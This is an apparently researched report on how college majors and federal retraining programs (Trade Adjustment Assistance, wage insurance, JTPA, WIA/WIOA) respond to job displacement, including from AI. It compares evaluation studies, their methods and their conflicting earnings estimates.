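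Graduates of colleges that taught newer material earned more, although those colleges also admit stronger students. The results suggest that colleges that expand by hiring temporary instructors may teach older material, because these instructors usually have less time for research. However, the measure uses academic articles as its standard, so it could miss new material such as the latest tools taught by a working programmer. Older material also isn't necessarily worse, since most of the mathematics a first-year student needs is very old.

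Skills that are up to date at graduation may become outdated. David Deming and Kadeem Noray, in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (2020), used job advertisements from 2007 to 2019 to measure how quickly employers change the skills they ask for in each occupation. Computing and engineering jobs changed especially fast. Graduates in those subjects start out earning much more than other graduates, but this advantage shrinks by more than half in their first decade at work. Deming and Noray argue that it shrinks because new graduates bring the latest skills while their older colleagues' skills become obsolete, and because many experienced workers then move to jobs that change more slowly.

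So starting pay, which students can easily look up, overstates what a technical major is worth over a career. The data end before generative AI. If AI makes technical skills obsolete faster, the early pay advantage could disappear sooner.

Changing assignments within existing courses is probably the quickest way to update a degree, since it needs no new major. In *The Capability Ladder*, Memari and Rudolph (2026) suggest letting beginners use AI to draft a program, then making them explain two of its errors, write their own tests and fix a bug live. The evidence that this helps is thin, because Memari and Rudolph have tried their approach only in one course over two semesters. They want colleges to concentrate on security, system design and checking AI's work, because these skills should stay useful whether AI or something else caused the hiring slump.

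### Quick adaptation or a delayed overreaction

The case that students are adapting well rests mostly on pay. Wilkie-Rogers estimates that computer science graduates in 2016 started on about $19,000 more than mechanical engineering graduates from the same college, and that the gap was less than $10,000 by 2024. Majors generally gained or lost students as their relative pay rose or fell between 2020 and 2024, and this pattern was strongest in science and engineering. Computer science's share of students fell fastest at the 25 programs with the best record of placing graduates in good technology jobs, where students may be better informed or have more alternatives.

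News about AI can't fully explain when the number of computer science majors began to fall. It peaked at Dartmouth in 2021 and at Grinnell College in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. Rising interest rates, overhiring during the pandemic and less favorable tax treatment of software research all reduced demand for programmers around the same time.

In 2024, computer science graduates still had higher starting pay than mechanical engineering graduates. Students seem to have reacted to the direction of pay rather than its level, a sensible response if the decline continues but a mistake if it reverses. Some also reacted to gossip about jobs. One Rice University student told Ovide and Van Dam that he chose mechanical engineering mainly to avoid competing with so many computer science applicants, and that he had noticed the memes about jobless graduates. At the University of Vermont,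 applications to computer science fell by more than half in two years, even though the field still paid well.

The pay evidence better supports the view that students adapt quickly when choosing a major, but their choices still take too long to affect supply. Hiring weakened in 2022, new majors peaked at CRA's departments in 2024, degrees will probably peak in 2026, and most students who enrolled in fall 2026 will graduate in 2030. The first class to choose with full knowledge of the hiring downturn will therefore graduate eight years after it began. To match demand perfectly, students entering in 2018 would have needed to know what employers would want in 2022.

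Nobody can yet tell whether the smaller classes will be too small. The students who left were right if AI keeps taking over programming, but employers could face a shortage around 2030 if cheaper software creates more work for people who can direct and check AI. The head of Neumont University, which specializes in technology degrees, predicts such a shortage, though he has an interest in saying so. Official projections that Memari and Rudolph cite show software developer jobs growing 18 percent between 2023 and 2033 and routine programming jobs shrinking 10 percent, but they predate the most capable AI systems.

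Colleges can shorten the delay by letting students choose later. Carleton College, where students declare a major by the end of their second year, has 73 computer science majors among its seniors and 34 among its juniors. Stanford, where students also declare late, awarded almost 14 percent fewer computer science bachelor's degrees in 2026 than the year before (Bensen, 2026, *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?*). Students who choose in their second year have to predict the job market only two years ahead, though they have less time to learn the subject.

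## Trade Adjustment Assistance, 1962–2022

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was the main American attempt to retrain workers who lost their jobs for one specific reason, foreign competition. It offered up to two years of training with income support, more than most displaced workers can get. The largest evaluation found that participants earned far less than similar workers for three years after losing their jobs, and 17 percent less in the fourth. A later study using a different method found that the program raised earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, though the yearly gain had disappeared by the tenth year. TAA also offered wage insurance, which temporarily replaced part of the pay that workers lost by taking a lower-paid job. The insurance got workers aged about 50 back into jobs sooner without retraining. TAA closed to new applicants in 2022.

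Congress created TAA in 1962 to compensate workers hurt by tariff cuts and rewrote it in the Trade Act of 1974. *Trade Adjustment Assistance Under the U.S. Trade Act of 1974* (1980) lists three goals: easing workers' move to new jobs, compensating them for their losses, and reducing political pressure for protection against imports. The last goal makes the program hard to judge, because TAA could have been worth its cost by making trade deals easier to pass, even if the training did little.

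### From layoff to classroom

Under the rules that Congress adopted in 2002, which the main evaluation covers, a laid-off worker reached training in five steps:

1. Petition. An employer, a union or a local job center asked the Labor Department to certify a group of workers.
2. Certification. A federal investigator decided whether foreign competition had caused the layoffs. The law allowed 40 days for this.
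3. Notification. The state got a list of affected workers from the employer and wrote to them. A certificate usually covered layoffs from one year before the petition to two years after the decision.
4. Enrollment. To keep their income support, workers had to start training within eight weeks of certification or 16 weeks of losing the job, whichever came later, unless the state gave them a waiver.
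5. Training. TAA paid for up to two years of it. Unemployment insurance usually ran out after 26 weeks, and TAA then paid the same weekly amount for another 26 weeks, plus up to 52 more for people still in training.

Training usually started later than the deadlines suggest. *Understanding the Employment Outcomes of Trainees in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Berk, 2012) found that the median trainee started a course 22 weeks after claiming unemployment insurance. The average was 32 weeks, because a minority started much later. Trainees then spent an average of 79 weeks enrolled, so the average trainee finished more than two years after losing their job.

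Waiting for certification caused some of the delay. Workers whose group already had a certificate when they lost their jobs started training after about 27 weeks, while those who waited more than six months for one started after about 46. D'Amico and Schochet found in *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (2012) that the enrollment deadlines did little to speed up enrollment because states granted so many waivers. Some areas also ran short of places in popular courses, and Berk cites a Wisconsin college with waits of up to two years for required nursing classes. Congress later provided $2 billion over four years for community colleges to add places and let students start at any time of year.

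Only about half of eligible workers received a substantial benefit such as training or income support. The share ranged from below 30 percent in some states to above 80 percent in others. About half of those who did took training that TAA paid for, so the program retrained roughly one eligible worker in four. In 2010, after Congress opened it to service workers, TAA served about 199,000 people. McKinsey estimated in 2026 that roughly 11 million Americans in declining occupations may need new jobs, about 55 times as many.

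Dolfin and Schochet (2012), in *The Benefits and Costs of the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, estimate that the program cost everyone other than participants $15,694 per participant in 2006 dollars. Income support made up $8,667 of that, training and allowances $5,786, and administration $1,105. These averages include the many participants who never trained. For more recent years, the Century Foundation, a think tank, puts the cost of training alone at $13,623 per participant, compared with $2,861 in the general federal program for displaced workers.

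### The four-year evaluation

The Labor Department hired two research firms, Mathematica and Social Policy Research Associates, to evaluate the 2002 program. They couldn't run a randomized trial because every eligible worker had a legal right to the benefits. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) used a matched comparison instead. The researchers picked 26 states at random and matched participants with people from the same areas who had lost manufacturing jobs and claimed unemployment insurance at about the same time but were not eligible for TAA.

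Researchers used characteristics such as age, sex, past earnings and local unemployment to estimate how likely each person was to be a TAA participant, then matched participants with comparison workers who had similar likelihoods. They refined the match with interview answers about health, schooling, union membership and years in the old job. The follow-up survey took place an average of 51 months after the unemployment claim and reached 2,054 participants and 1,796 comparison workers.

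TAA greatly increased training. About 66 percent of participants took a course, compared with 27 percent of the comparison group. Participants averaged 49 weeks in education or training, compared with six, and about 51 percent earned a certificate or degree, compared with 21 percent. Their work and pay, in 2006 dollars, were as follows.

| Year after claim | Weeks worked: participants | Weeks worked: comparison group | Earnings: participants | Earnings: comparison group | Earnings gap |
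|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 25.5 | $3,053 | $15,728 | −$12,674 |
| 2 | 18.9 | 37.8 | $9,574 | $22,561 | −$12,987 |
| 3 | 28.1 | 37.1 | $13,548 | $20,999 | −$7,451 |
| 4 | 33.0 | 35.0 | $15,917 | $19,189 | −$3,273 |

Most of the early gap arises because few people can hold a job while taking a full-time course. After the first year, participants were about as likely as comparison workers to be either working or training, but comparison workers were earning wages and, in many cases, gaining experience in a new job. Among people who found work again, comparison workers took an average of 36 weeks and participants took 86. Over the four years, participants earned about $37,000 less, and income support did not make up the difference.

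Participants under 30 lost the most earnings at first, because they trained the most, but by the middle of the third year their earnings were no longer distinguishable from those of their matches. Older participants stayed behind for all four years. This matters because the average trainee was 46 and had spent 12 years in the lost job.

People who trained ended up better off than those who only took income support. In the last quarter of the survey, 74 percent of trainees had jobs, compared with 73 percent of the workers matched to them. Trainees still earned $569 less that quarter, but the gap had been $1,063 three quarters earlier. If the gap had kept shrinking at that pace, trainees would have caught up about five years after losing their jobs, but the survey ended before then.

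### Working in the new field

Only 37 percent of people who trained for an occupation and had a job in the fourth year worked in the field they had trained for. The share was above half for nurses and other health practitioners, production workers and drivers, but about a quarter to a third for health aides, office staff and repair workers. The high share for production workers may be misleading, because Berk used broad occupational groups and some of these workers may have returned to their old kind of work.

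Trainees who found work in their new field earned much more than those who did not. In the fourth year, after adjusting for personal and course characteristics, women earned about $19,900 in their field and about $14,700 outside it, while men earned about $24,200 and $18,300. Part of the difference came from working more weeks. Some of it may also arise because employers hire the more capable or determined trainees.

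Health practitioners were the only trainees whose new pay fully matched their old pay. Their courses were relatively long, and fewer than 8 percent of trainees took one. Berk found no clear link between course length and later earnings. Trainees who had taken a test of what jobs suited them were somewhat more likely to work in their field, but information about which occupations were in demand made no detectable difference. This casts some doubt on the idea that better forecasts of skill demand would fix retraining, although some of the information may have been outdated or not local.

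People who began training within 13 weeks of their claim earned about $21,000 in the fourth year, while those who waited a year or more earned about $15,700. Waiting probably accounts for only part of the difference, because late starters were more likely to still be in class and early starters may have been better organized.

### Whether it was worth the money

Dolfin and Schochet calculated that TAA left society $53,802 worse off per participant. Lost pay and fringe benefits accounted for $43,266, the program's own costs for $8,086, and other public services for most of the rest. Income support counts as a transfer from taxpayers to participants, so the total includes only the cost of administering it. The loss was larger for participants under 30 than for those over 60, because young participants trained more and gave up more earnings to do it.

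The calculation assumes that TAA had no effect on earnings after the fourth year. If the training raised earnings after that, the loss was smaller. Participants themselves would break even only if they earned $2,124 a year more than the comparison group from the fifth year until retirement. A gain of that size is not implausible for a year or more of training, but there was no sign of it in the first four years.

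Critics such as Muhlhausen (2013), in *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, cited the evaluation as proof that the program was ineffective and costly. Dolfin and Schochet had anticipated this kind of criticism, arguing that TAA's benefits would exceed its costs if it made even a modest contribution to passing trade deals. That may be right, but it supports compensating workers and gives no reason to think retraining works.

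### Lenient and strict investigators

Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained*, reached a more favorable result by comparing workers whose petitions were assigned to different Labor Department investigators, some of whom approved more petitions than others. For example, one investigator might approve 80 percent of petitions and another 60 percent, and workers from otherwise similar plants might later earn $1,000 more on average if the first investigator handled their petition. Assuming the investigator affects workers only through the decision, the 20-point difference in approvals caused the $1,000 difference in earnings, so approval raises earnings by $1,000/0.20, or $5,000.

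Hyman applied this idea to about 300,000 workers, using 20 years of Census Bureau earnings records. Workers who probably took up the benefits gave up about $10,000 in income while training, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers whose petitions had failed. About a third of the gain came from higher pay and the rest from working more. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained* (2022), a later version of the study issued by the Census Bureau, gives the same ten-year gain.

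The annual gain fell to zero by the tenth year. Hyman attributes this to courses teaching skills that employers wanted at the time but that soon became obsolete. Two findings support this explanation. Gains faded only in states where training was short, and 62 percent of TAA courses led to vocational qualifications that took less time than typical college degrees. But states with longer courses may differ in other ways, and the gain may have shrunk partly because untrained workers slowly found better jobs.

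Despite these gains, the return on public spending was modest. Hyman estimated an annual return of 0 to 9.1 percent, counting training, income support and lost earnings as costs. Hyman considers this a lower bound, partly because some approved workers never used the benefits. The estimate leaves out any extra layoffs by firms that knew their workers would get help.

### Why the two studies disagree

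Different follow-up periods can't fully explain why the two studies disagree. The evaluation stopped after four years, when participants were only just catching up, while the gains Hyman found built up over ten. But the studies also disagree about the early years. The evaluation found that participants earned about $25,700 less than their matches in the first two years alone, while Hyman estimated that trainees gave up about $10,000 in income.

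The evaluation probably compared people with different job prospects. More than 80 percent of participants used up their unemployment insurance, compared with about 45 percent of their matches. Some participants may have stayed out of work because TAA offered training and longer benefits, so their low earnings would be an effect of the program. Others may have joined because they couldn't find work, and would have had low earnings without the program. Matching on past earnings and schooling can't separate these groups.

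Schochet and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing only people who had used up their benefits. In that comparison, trainees were 11 percentage points more likely than their matches to have a job in the final quarter, their earnings were not significantly different, and the estimated net cost to society fell by about half, to $27,494 per participant. They regard these results as the upper bound on what TAA achieved. Hyman's method avoids much of the problem because it compares workers whose employers all petitioned and doesn't depend on who chose to sign up.

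The recession that began in December 2007 also hurt the program's results. Many trainees finished their courses and looked for work during it, while comparison workers had often found jobs before it started. In the fourth year, participants who had claimed unemployment insurance before 2006 earned less than their matches, while those who claimed in 2006 or later earned about as much as theirs. Participants did almost equally well in both groups, but the later comparison workers did worse because they also had to look for jobs in a bad market.

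Finally, Hyman's estimate applies to workers with borderline petitions, which one investigator would approve and another would reject, while the evaluation covers the average participant. Workers whose plant had clearly lost out to imports might gain more or less from retraining than those borderline cases.

Hyman's design seems more reliable for judging whether TAA raised earnings, because it depends less on measuring every difference between workers. The evaluation is the better source on how the program operated and how long people took to return to work. Even by Hyman's estimates, retraining took years to pay off, and the gains lasted less than a decade.

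### Insurance against lower pay

Wage insurance began in 2002 as a small alternative for TAA workers aged 50 and over, for whom a long course might not pay off before retirement. It paid half the difference between the old and new wages for up to two years, with a total limit of $10,000, if the new job paid no more than $50,000. A worker who went from $45,000 to $35,000 would get $5,000 a year. Few people used it at first, partly because they had to find a job within 26 weeks and couldn't have already taken TAA training or income support. Congress replaced it with a permanent version in 2009.

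Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, used the minimum age of 50 to measure the effect of wage insurance. Workers who lose a job just after turning 50 are much like those who lose one just before, but only the older group qualifies. The data covered 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms.

Disability insurance rules also change at 50, which could lead some older workers to stop working. To remove that effect, Hyman and colleagues subtracted the change in earnings and employment at 50 among workers whose TAA petitions the Labor Department had denied. Those workers faced the same disability rules but couldn't get wage insurance.

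Workers eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years than workers just too young to qualify, but this advantage disappeared after four years. Over the four years, eligible workers earned over $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments, a gain of about a quarter over the younger group's $68,630. The gain came mostly from spending nearly four months less out of work. The younger group could still get training and income support, so these are gains over the ordinary TAA offer.

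Workers with wage insurance search harder and are willing to accept lower offers, because the payment makes a low-paid job more attractive. Hyman and colleagues found no evidence that this led to lower wages or worse employers. Eligible workers were no more likely to change industry, although some supporters had hoped they would be. The program paid for itself, because the government collected more tax and paid less unemployment insurance.

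These results may not hold for younger workers, who have more time to benefit from new skills, or for a much larger program in which insured workers compete with each other for the same jobs. Trials in Canada and Germany had weaker results, but both made participation difficult. Canada required workers to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and Germany required them to apply before starting the new job.

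Data from Virginia suggest that wage insurance and TAA training may lead to similar long-run earnings and employment (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021, *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*). If so, wage insurance gets people of about 50 to those outcomes sooner, provided there are jobs they can already do.

### The 2022 lapse and the problem of cause

When TAA's legal authority expired on July 1, 2022, the Labor Department stopped accepting petitions and certifying new groups of workers, though workers who had already qualified could continue their benefits. Congress had often renewed the program as part of a bargain over trade deals, and by 2022 it had little interest in new deals. Later attempts at renewal failed, and the program still appears closed to new applicants in late 2026.

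Reopening TAA on the old terms would do little for workers who lose their jobs to AI, because the program paid only when trade was the cause. Investigators could look for rising imports, customers who had switched to foreign suppliers, or production that had moved abroad. AI's role in a layoff is harder to document. A company might use AI to do the work of the people it lays off, lose business to a competitor that uses it, or cut staff to pay for it. It might also blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or avoid mentioning AI to protect its reputation.

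Indirect job losses were hard to cover even when trade caused them. In 2002 Congress extended TAA to workers at suppliers of trade-hit firms, but few of them petitioned, and state officials suspected that many didn't know they could. Workers at a call center that loses a contract because its client has started using a chatbot would be in a similar position.

The evidence on AI and jobs so far suggests that requiring proof that AI caused a layoff would also exclude many of the people affected. Employers have mostly cut back on hiring young workers rather than laying people off, and someone who was never hired has no layoff to certify. When layoffs do occur, it would be hard to prove that AI caused them. Researchers with payroll records for millions of people still can't say how much of the fall in young people's employment is due to AI, and a federal investigator with 40 days and one company's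 accounts is unlikely to do better. Even in trade cases, eligibility depended partly on luck because investigators reached different decisions on similar cases, and Hyman's method relied on those differences.

Certifying whole occupations could be faster, and The Century Foundation has proposed a Labor Department list for job losses from automation. But an occupation's exposure to AI is weak evidence of why a particular person lost a job, so a list would include some people who lost their jobs for other reasons and leave out others whom AI did displace. If Congress offered wage insurance to every displaced worker, the program could pay benefits without determining the cause of each layoff, because it would need only old and new pay, which are on record.

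## Federal job training for American adults

With TAA closed, most Americans who need retraining after losing a job must rely on the general federal program, which now operates under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) of 2014. It funds training for about 200,000 people a year, probably no more than 50,000 of them through its program for displaced workers. In randomized trials, a 1980s version of the program raised adults' earnings modestly, while offering training under its successor made no detectable difference. The newest evidence on workers from AI-exposed jobs is more encouraging, with estimated earnings gains of about $3,000 a quarter by 2022–2024. But it comes from a matched comparison rather than a randomized trial, and a second study of the same government records found almost no benefit from training.

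### From the manpower act to WIOA

The Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962 created the first large federal training program, partly to help workers cope with automation. The program had 1.9 million participants between 1963 and 1972, according to *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining* (Jacobs, 2025). It typically trained men as machinists, mechanics and welders and women as office workers. Congress replaced the program in 1973, then replaced its successor in 1982 with the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), which focused on disadvantaged people and gave control to local councils that included employers. The Workforce Investment Act (WIA) of 1998 opened job centers to everyone and gave trainees accounts they could use to choose their own courses. The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) of 2014 kept most of this structure.

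### Who gets trained

Anyone can use a job center's listings, but a counselor has to approve training, and local offices can run out of money for it. About 500,000 people a year take part in the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act's two main programs for adults, according to *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026), published by Google DeepMind. The Adult program mostly serves people near the poverty line, and the Dislocated Worker program mostly serves older people who have lost steady jobs. The programs' 200,000 training vouchers cost about $500 million, or $2,500 each. The government spends about 50 times as much on Pell Grants for college students.

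Most people who use the wider system get help finding a job but no training. Jacobs and Canedy analyzed about 23 million completed periods of participation, mostly from 2017 to 2023, and found only 4.5 percent included training. Of the roughly 1.1 million that did, 23 percent were in the Dislocated Worker program, or about 30,000 to 35,000 displaced workers a year. A second dataset, described below, implies nearly 50,000. Both figures leave out people enrolled in more than one program.

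These numbers are small compared with the number of people AI could displace. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, counted 6.1 million workers, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, who are highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt. If a tenth of them lost their jobs in one year, that would be at least 12 times as many people as the Dislocated Worker program now trains. The United States spends 0.3 percent of its national output on unemployment insurance and job training combined, while Denmark spends 3 percent, according to Workshift's *Ensuring That AI Helps Workers*.

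Trainees most often go into trucking and health care. About 16 percent of those whose later occupation is on record became truck drivers, 5 percent registered nurses, 5 percent practical nurses and 3 percent medical assistants. Before training, the most common jobs were customer service representative, cashier and warehouse laborer. Some of these changes clearly move people into better jobs, but Jacobs and Canedy cite an estimate by David Deming that about 40 percent of participants end up in low-wage support jobs such as nursing assistant. Deming also found that trainees must choose among more than 75,000 programs without comparable data on how well each works.

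The people who get training differ from the typical worker displaced in mid-career. Their median age is 30, compared with 39 for other participants, and 62 percent have low incomes, compared with 20 percent of the others.

### The Job Training Partnership Act trial

The Labor Department commissioned the first large randomized trial of the general program in 1986. *The Benefits and Costs of JTPA Title II-A Programs* (Bloom, Orr and colleagues, 1997) reports that about 21,000 disadvantaged adults and out-of-school youths applied at 16 local offices around the country, and a lottery decided who could enroll. Applicants who lost could not enter the program for 18 months, though they could look for training elsewhere. Courses typically lasted three to four months.

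Over the first 30 months, the offer of a place raised women's earnings by about $1,200, or 10 percent, and men's by about $1,000, or 5 percent. Around a third of those offered a place never enrolled, so the gain for those who did was probably about 50 percent larger, but still less than $200 a quarter.

Young people gained little or nothing from the program, and young men in it at first earned less than the comparison group. When the final report came out, Labor Secretary Robert Reich called for better ways of serving disadvantaged youths, according to Education Week (1994).

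The adults' gains may not have lasted. GAO, the agency that audits federal programs for Congress, tracked participants' earnings for five years through Social Security records. By the fifth year, it found no statistically significant difference in earnings for any group, though it warned that flaws in the trial's design ruled out firm conclusions. Jacobs describes the trial as showing no significant improvement in earnings. That fits the results for young people and for the fifth year, but not the adults' results in the first 30 months.

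### The "gold standard" evaluation

The next trial, which its researchers called the gold standard evaluation, covered WIA. It enrolled more than 34,000 job seekers in 28 local areas between November 2011 and April 2013. The researchers drew the areas at random from nearly the whole country, so the results describe the national program better than those of the JTPA trial, whose local offices had volunteered. A lottery put each person in one of three groups, and the limits on services lasted 15 months. Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2017) reports outcomes over the 30 months after enrollment.

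| Services the program offered | Share who took any training within 30 months |
|---|---|
| Basic services only, such as job listings | 34% |
| Basic services and one-on-one help from staff | 41% |
| Basic services, one-on-one help and training | 50% |

Offering training did not raise earnings. People who were offered it earned slightly less than the second group at first, while more of them were in class. By the end, the two groups had about the same earnings and employment. Only 41 percent of those who trained for a particular occupation found a job in it.

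The trial was a weak test of training itself, because the lottery had little effect on who took training. Many people in the other groups found courses elsewhere, and only 31 percent of those offered WIA training took it up in the first 15 months. The offer therefore led only nine more people in every hundred to take a course. If training had raised each of those nine people's earnings by $1,000 a quarter, the average difference between the groups would have been $90 a quarter, which a trial of this size could easily miss. Mathematica calls the evidence on training inconclusive for this reason.

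One-on-one help did better. In surveys, people who could get it reported earning about $7,100, or 20 percent, more over 30 months than those offered only basic services. Government earnings records show a smaller but still significant gain of $3,300, or 7 percent, over three years. These gains are surprising because people averaged only 27 extra minutes with staff. They also took more skills assessments and workshops, and counselors may have steered them toward better courses, since those who trained were more likely to earn a credential.

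Both parts of the result depend on conditions at the time. Unemployment was around 8 percent when most people joined, program funding was at its lowest in more than a decade, and many local offices ran out of training money. In the Mathematica report, Fortson, Rotz and colleagues (2017) caution that a stronger economy or a better-funded program might have produced different results. They think the findings still apply under WIOA, which offers much the same services to the same kinds of people.

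### Displaced workers at community colleges

The subjects displaced workers study may matter more than whether they enroll at all. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan tested this in *Estimating the Returns to Community College Schooling for Displaced Workers* (2005) by linking the earnings records of people who had lost jobs in Washington State in the early 1990s to their community college transcripts. They estimated how much each worker's earnings changed with the number and type of credits, compared with displaced workers who took no courses.

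An academic year of courses raised long-term earnings by about 9 percent for men and 13 percent for women. A year of technical vocational, mathematics and science courses raised them by about 14 percent for men and 29 percent for women. Less technical courses had little or no effect.

Even the technical courses did not fully restore the earnings workers lost with their jobs. The same three economists had found in 1993 that long-serving workers who left struggling Pennsylvania firms lost about 25 percent of their earnings in the long run. A man whose pay fell from $50,000 to $37,500 and then rose 14 percent would earn $42,750, recovering less than half of the loss.

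Students chose their own courses, and those who took technical ones may have done well because they were better at mathematics. But the pattern matches the results of TAA, where only trainees who became health practitioners fully replaced their old pay. It also poses a problem for speed, because a full academic year takes nearly twice as long as the roughly five-month course that WIA trainees typically completed.

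### Workers from AI-exposed jobs

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) provides the first national estimate of how well federal training serves people from AI-exposed occupations. The study started with about 1.67 million spells of training under WIA and WIOA between 2012 and 2023. It matched each trainee with someone who had received only job search help, left the program in the same year, and came from the same broad occupational group and the same fifth of occupations by AI exposure. The two also had to be similar in age, sex, race, education, receipt of benefits and location.

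The researchers compared the two people's earnings over three quarters after they left the program. They divided occupations at the median of a 2018 exposure score that rates how suitable a job's tasks are for machine learning. These estimates come from the August 2025 version.

| Group of trainees | Gain per quarter over matches |
|---|---|
| Came from a less exposed occupation | $1,945 |
| Came from a more exposed occupation | $1,466 |
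| Trained for a less exposed occupation | $2,272 |
| Trained for a more exposed occupation | $1,039 |

Workers from exposed occupations gained about 25 percent less than other trainees, but their gain was still large, at about 13 percent of their earlier pay. Hyman and colleagues call its size surprising.

They also report a 29 percent penalty for training for AI-intensive work, based on a gain of $1,039 against an average of $1,466 for trainees from exposed occupations. The gap is 54 percent when compared with people who trained for less exposed work. People who choose different fields probably differ in other ways too, so neither figure shows how much one person would lose by choosing the more exposed field.

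Trainees and their matches had nearly identical earnings in the three quarters before they entered the program, even though the researchers did not match on pay. This makes it less likely that trainees were better workers to begin with. But 30 percent of trainees from exposed occupations had a job when they enrolled, compared with 20 percent of their matches, which may mean the trainees had better prospects. The study could also use only 108,215 spells, because many local offices do not record occupations.

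The estimates also leave out the pay people gave up while training. Trainees from exposed occupations stayed in the program almost two quarters longer than their matches. Someone who lost two quarters of pay at their old rate of about $11,000 a quarter would need nearly four years to earn it back at $1,466 a quarter. Many trainees would lose less, because they worked part-time or would have been unemployed anyway.

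### How the result changed

The latest version of the paper by Hyman and colleagues uses data through 2024, and its abstract reports a different main finding. Returns to training for workers from exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 by 2022–2024, while returns for other workers were high throughout. An earlier revision reported a similar rise, from $900 to $2,900.

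This is less of a reversal than it seems, because the August version already found that the gains came mostly from the most recent years. Its main estimate, however, averaged over the whole period. If three-quarters of exposed trainees gained $1,000 a quarter and the rest gained $3,000, the average would be $1,500, close to the original estimate.

Hyman and colleagues' explanation for the rise changed more. In August, they emphasized that employers were short of workers after the pandemic and may have been more willing to hire people whose main qualification was a short course. They now attribute the rise mainly to trainees moving into less AI-exposed occupations and, to a lesser extent, to an increase in courses teaching skills that complement AI.

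The difference matters for large-scale retraining, because returns caused by a shortage of workers would fall in a recession, when the most people need training. Returns that come from moving away from exposed work could last as long as the less exposed jobs do. Both explanations could be true, since changing occupation is easier when employers are short of workers. Past research does not settle the question either. A review of more than 200 evaluations of job programs by David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber suggested that the programs work better when unemployment is high.

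AI can't explain much of the rise. ChatGPT was new or not yet released for much of 2022–2024, and these workers had lost their jobs for many reasons. Karen Ni, one of the study's authors, gave the example of a regional office closing in Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?*. She also warned against generalizing to everyone from a sample of mostly lower-income workers.

### Which occupations count as "retrainable"

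Hyman and colleagues also ranked occupations by an AI Retrainability Index, which has a narrower meaning than its name suggests. In the August version, an occupation's score is the sum, over every occupation *j* that its trainees moved to, of

(1/n) × E × M

where n is the number of trainees who made that move. E is how much more AI-exposed their new work was than their old work, minus the same change for their matches. M is their pay gain relative to their matches, rescaled so that the worst result becomes 0 and the best becomes 1.

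Because M is never negative, only moves into more exposed work can raise the score. For example, trainees who move into more exposed jobs (E = 0.5) with a middling pay gain (M = 0.4) add 0.2 before division by n, while those who move into less exposed jobs (E = −0.5) with the largest pay gain (M = 1) subtract 0.5. The move that raises pay the most therefore lowers the score. Dividing by n also gives rare moves more weight than common ones, although Hyman and colleagues report that the rankings change little under other formulas.

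Only three of 23 broad occupational groups had a positive score: legal work, computing and mathematics, and arts, design and media. Paralegals, the largest legal occupation in the data, often moved into jobs such as insurance claims clerk. That counts as success on the index, but AI may also take over claims processing. Customer service representatives, whose group ranked second from last, often became truck drivers or movers. Many nursing assistants earned more by becoming registered nurses, but nursing assistants also ranked low because their new work was about as exposed to AI as the old.

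The study's claim that 25 to 40 percent of occupations are "AI-retrainable" uses a separate test. An occupation passes if its average trainee, compared with a matched worker, moved to work at least as exposed to AI, relative to each one's starting job, and did at least as well on pay. The share that passes is 21 to 23 percent when the test counts only trainees from the more exposed half of occupations. The plain earnings estimates, which favor leaving exposed work, are more useful to a worker deciding whether to retrain.

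### The Google DeepMind study

Jacobs and Canedy are much less optimistic. They found that most people who used WIOA did not end up in jobs less exposed to automation. Where the records allowed a comparison, 27 percent of participants returned to the same occupation and 45 percent to the same industry.

Their Retrainability Index, a different measure despite the similar name, runs from −1 to 1. Half of it depends on the change in pay and the other half on whether the new job involves less routine mental and manual work. Routine work follows set procedures, so it is a reasonable guide to which jobs earlier computers could take over, but a poor guide to which ones AI could. Jacobs and Canedy acknowledge that a worker who moves to less routine work may become more exposed to AI.

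The average score was 0.05, close to no change, and nearly all of the improvement came from pay. More than three-quarters of trainees earned more afterward, but they had previously earned only about half as much as people who did not train. Jacobs and Canedy argue that much of this gain may be a recovery that would have happened without the training. For example, someone who normally earns $8,000 a quarter might enroll after their earnings fall to $5,000 and then return to $8,000. A simple before-and-after comparison would count the $3,000 increase as an effect of the program.

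To deal with this, they matched 64,527 trainees with similar participants who did not train, this time taking earlier pay into account. Trainees scored 0.009 lower on the index, a tiny difference. People in registered apprenticeships, which combine a paid job with instruction, scored 0.038 higher than their matches, but there were only 1,483 pairs, and apprentices were younger and more likely to be employed already.

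The study has serious gaps. Jacobs and Canedy could calculate the index from occupations for only about 1 percent of records. Using industries instead covered nearly half, but changes in an industry's average routineness barely predicted changes in a participant's own job. The 45 percent figure for returning to the same industry also counts participants who never received training, who were the great majority, so it describes the whole system and is weak evidence against training.

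### What would settle the disagreement

The argument about recovery weakens simple before-and-after comparisons more than it weakens the results of Hyman and colleagues. Their trainees and the people they were matched with had both lost ground before entering the program, so any recovery common to both groups cancels out. The outcome in the DeepMind matching also combines pay and job type, so the near-zero result is compatible with a gain in pay.

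The rise in returns could still be misleading. Jacobs and Canedy found that the share of all participants whose index score improved fell from 65 percent in the 2020 program year to 48 percent in 2023. Most participants received only job search help, as did the comparison group used by Hyman and colleagues. If that comparison group fared worse over time, the measured return to training would rise even if trainees did no better.

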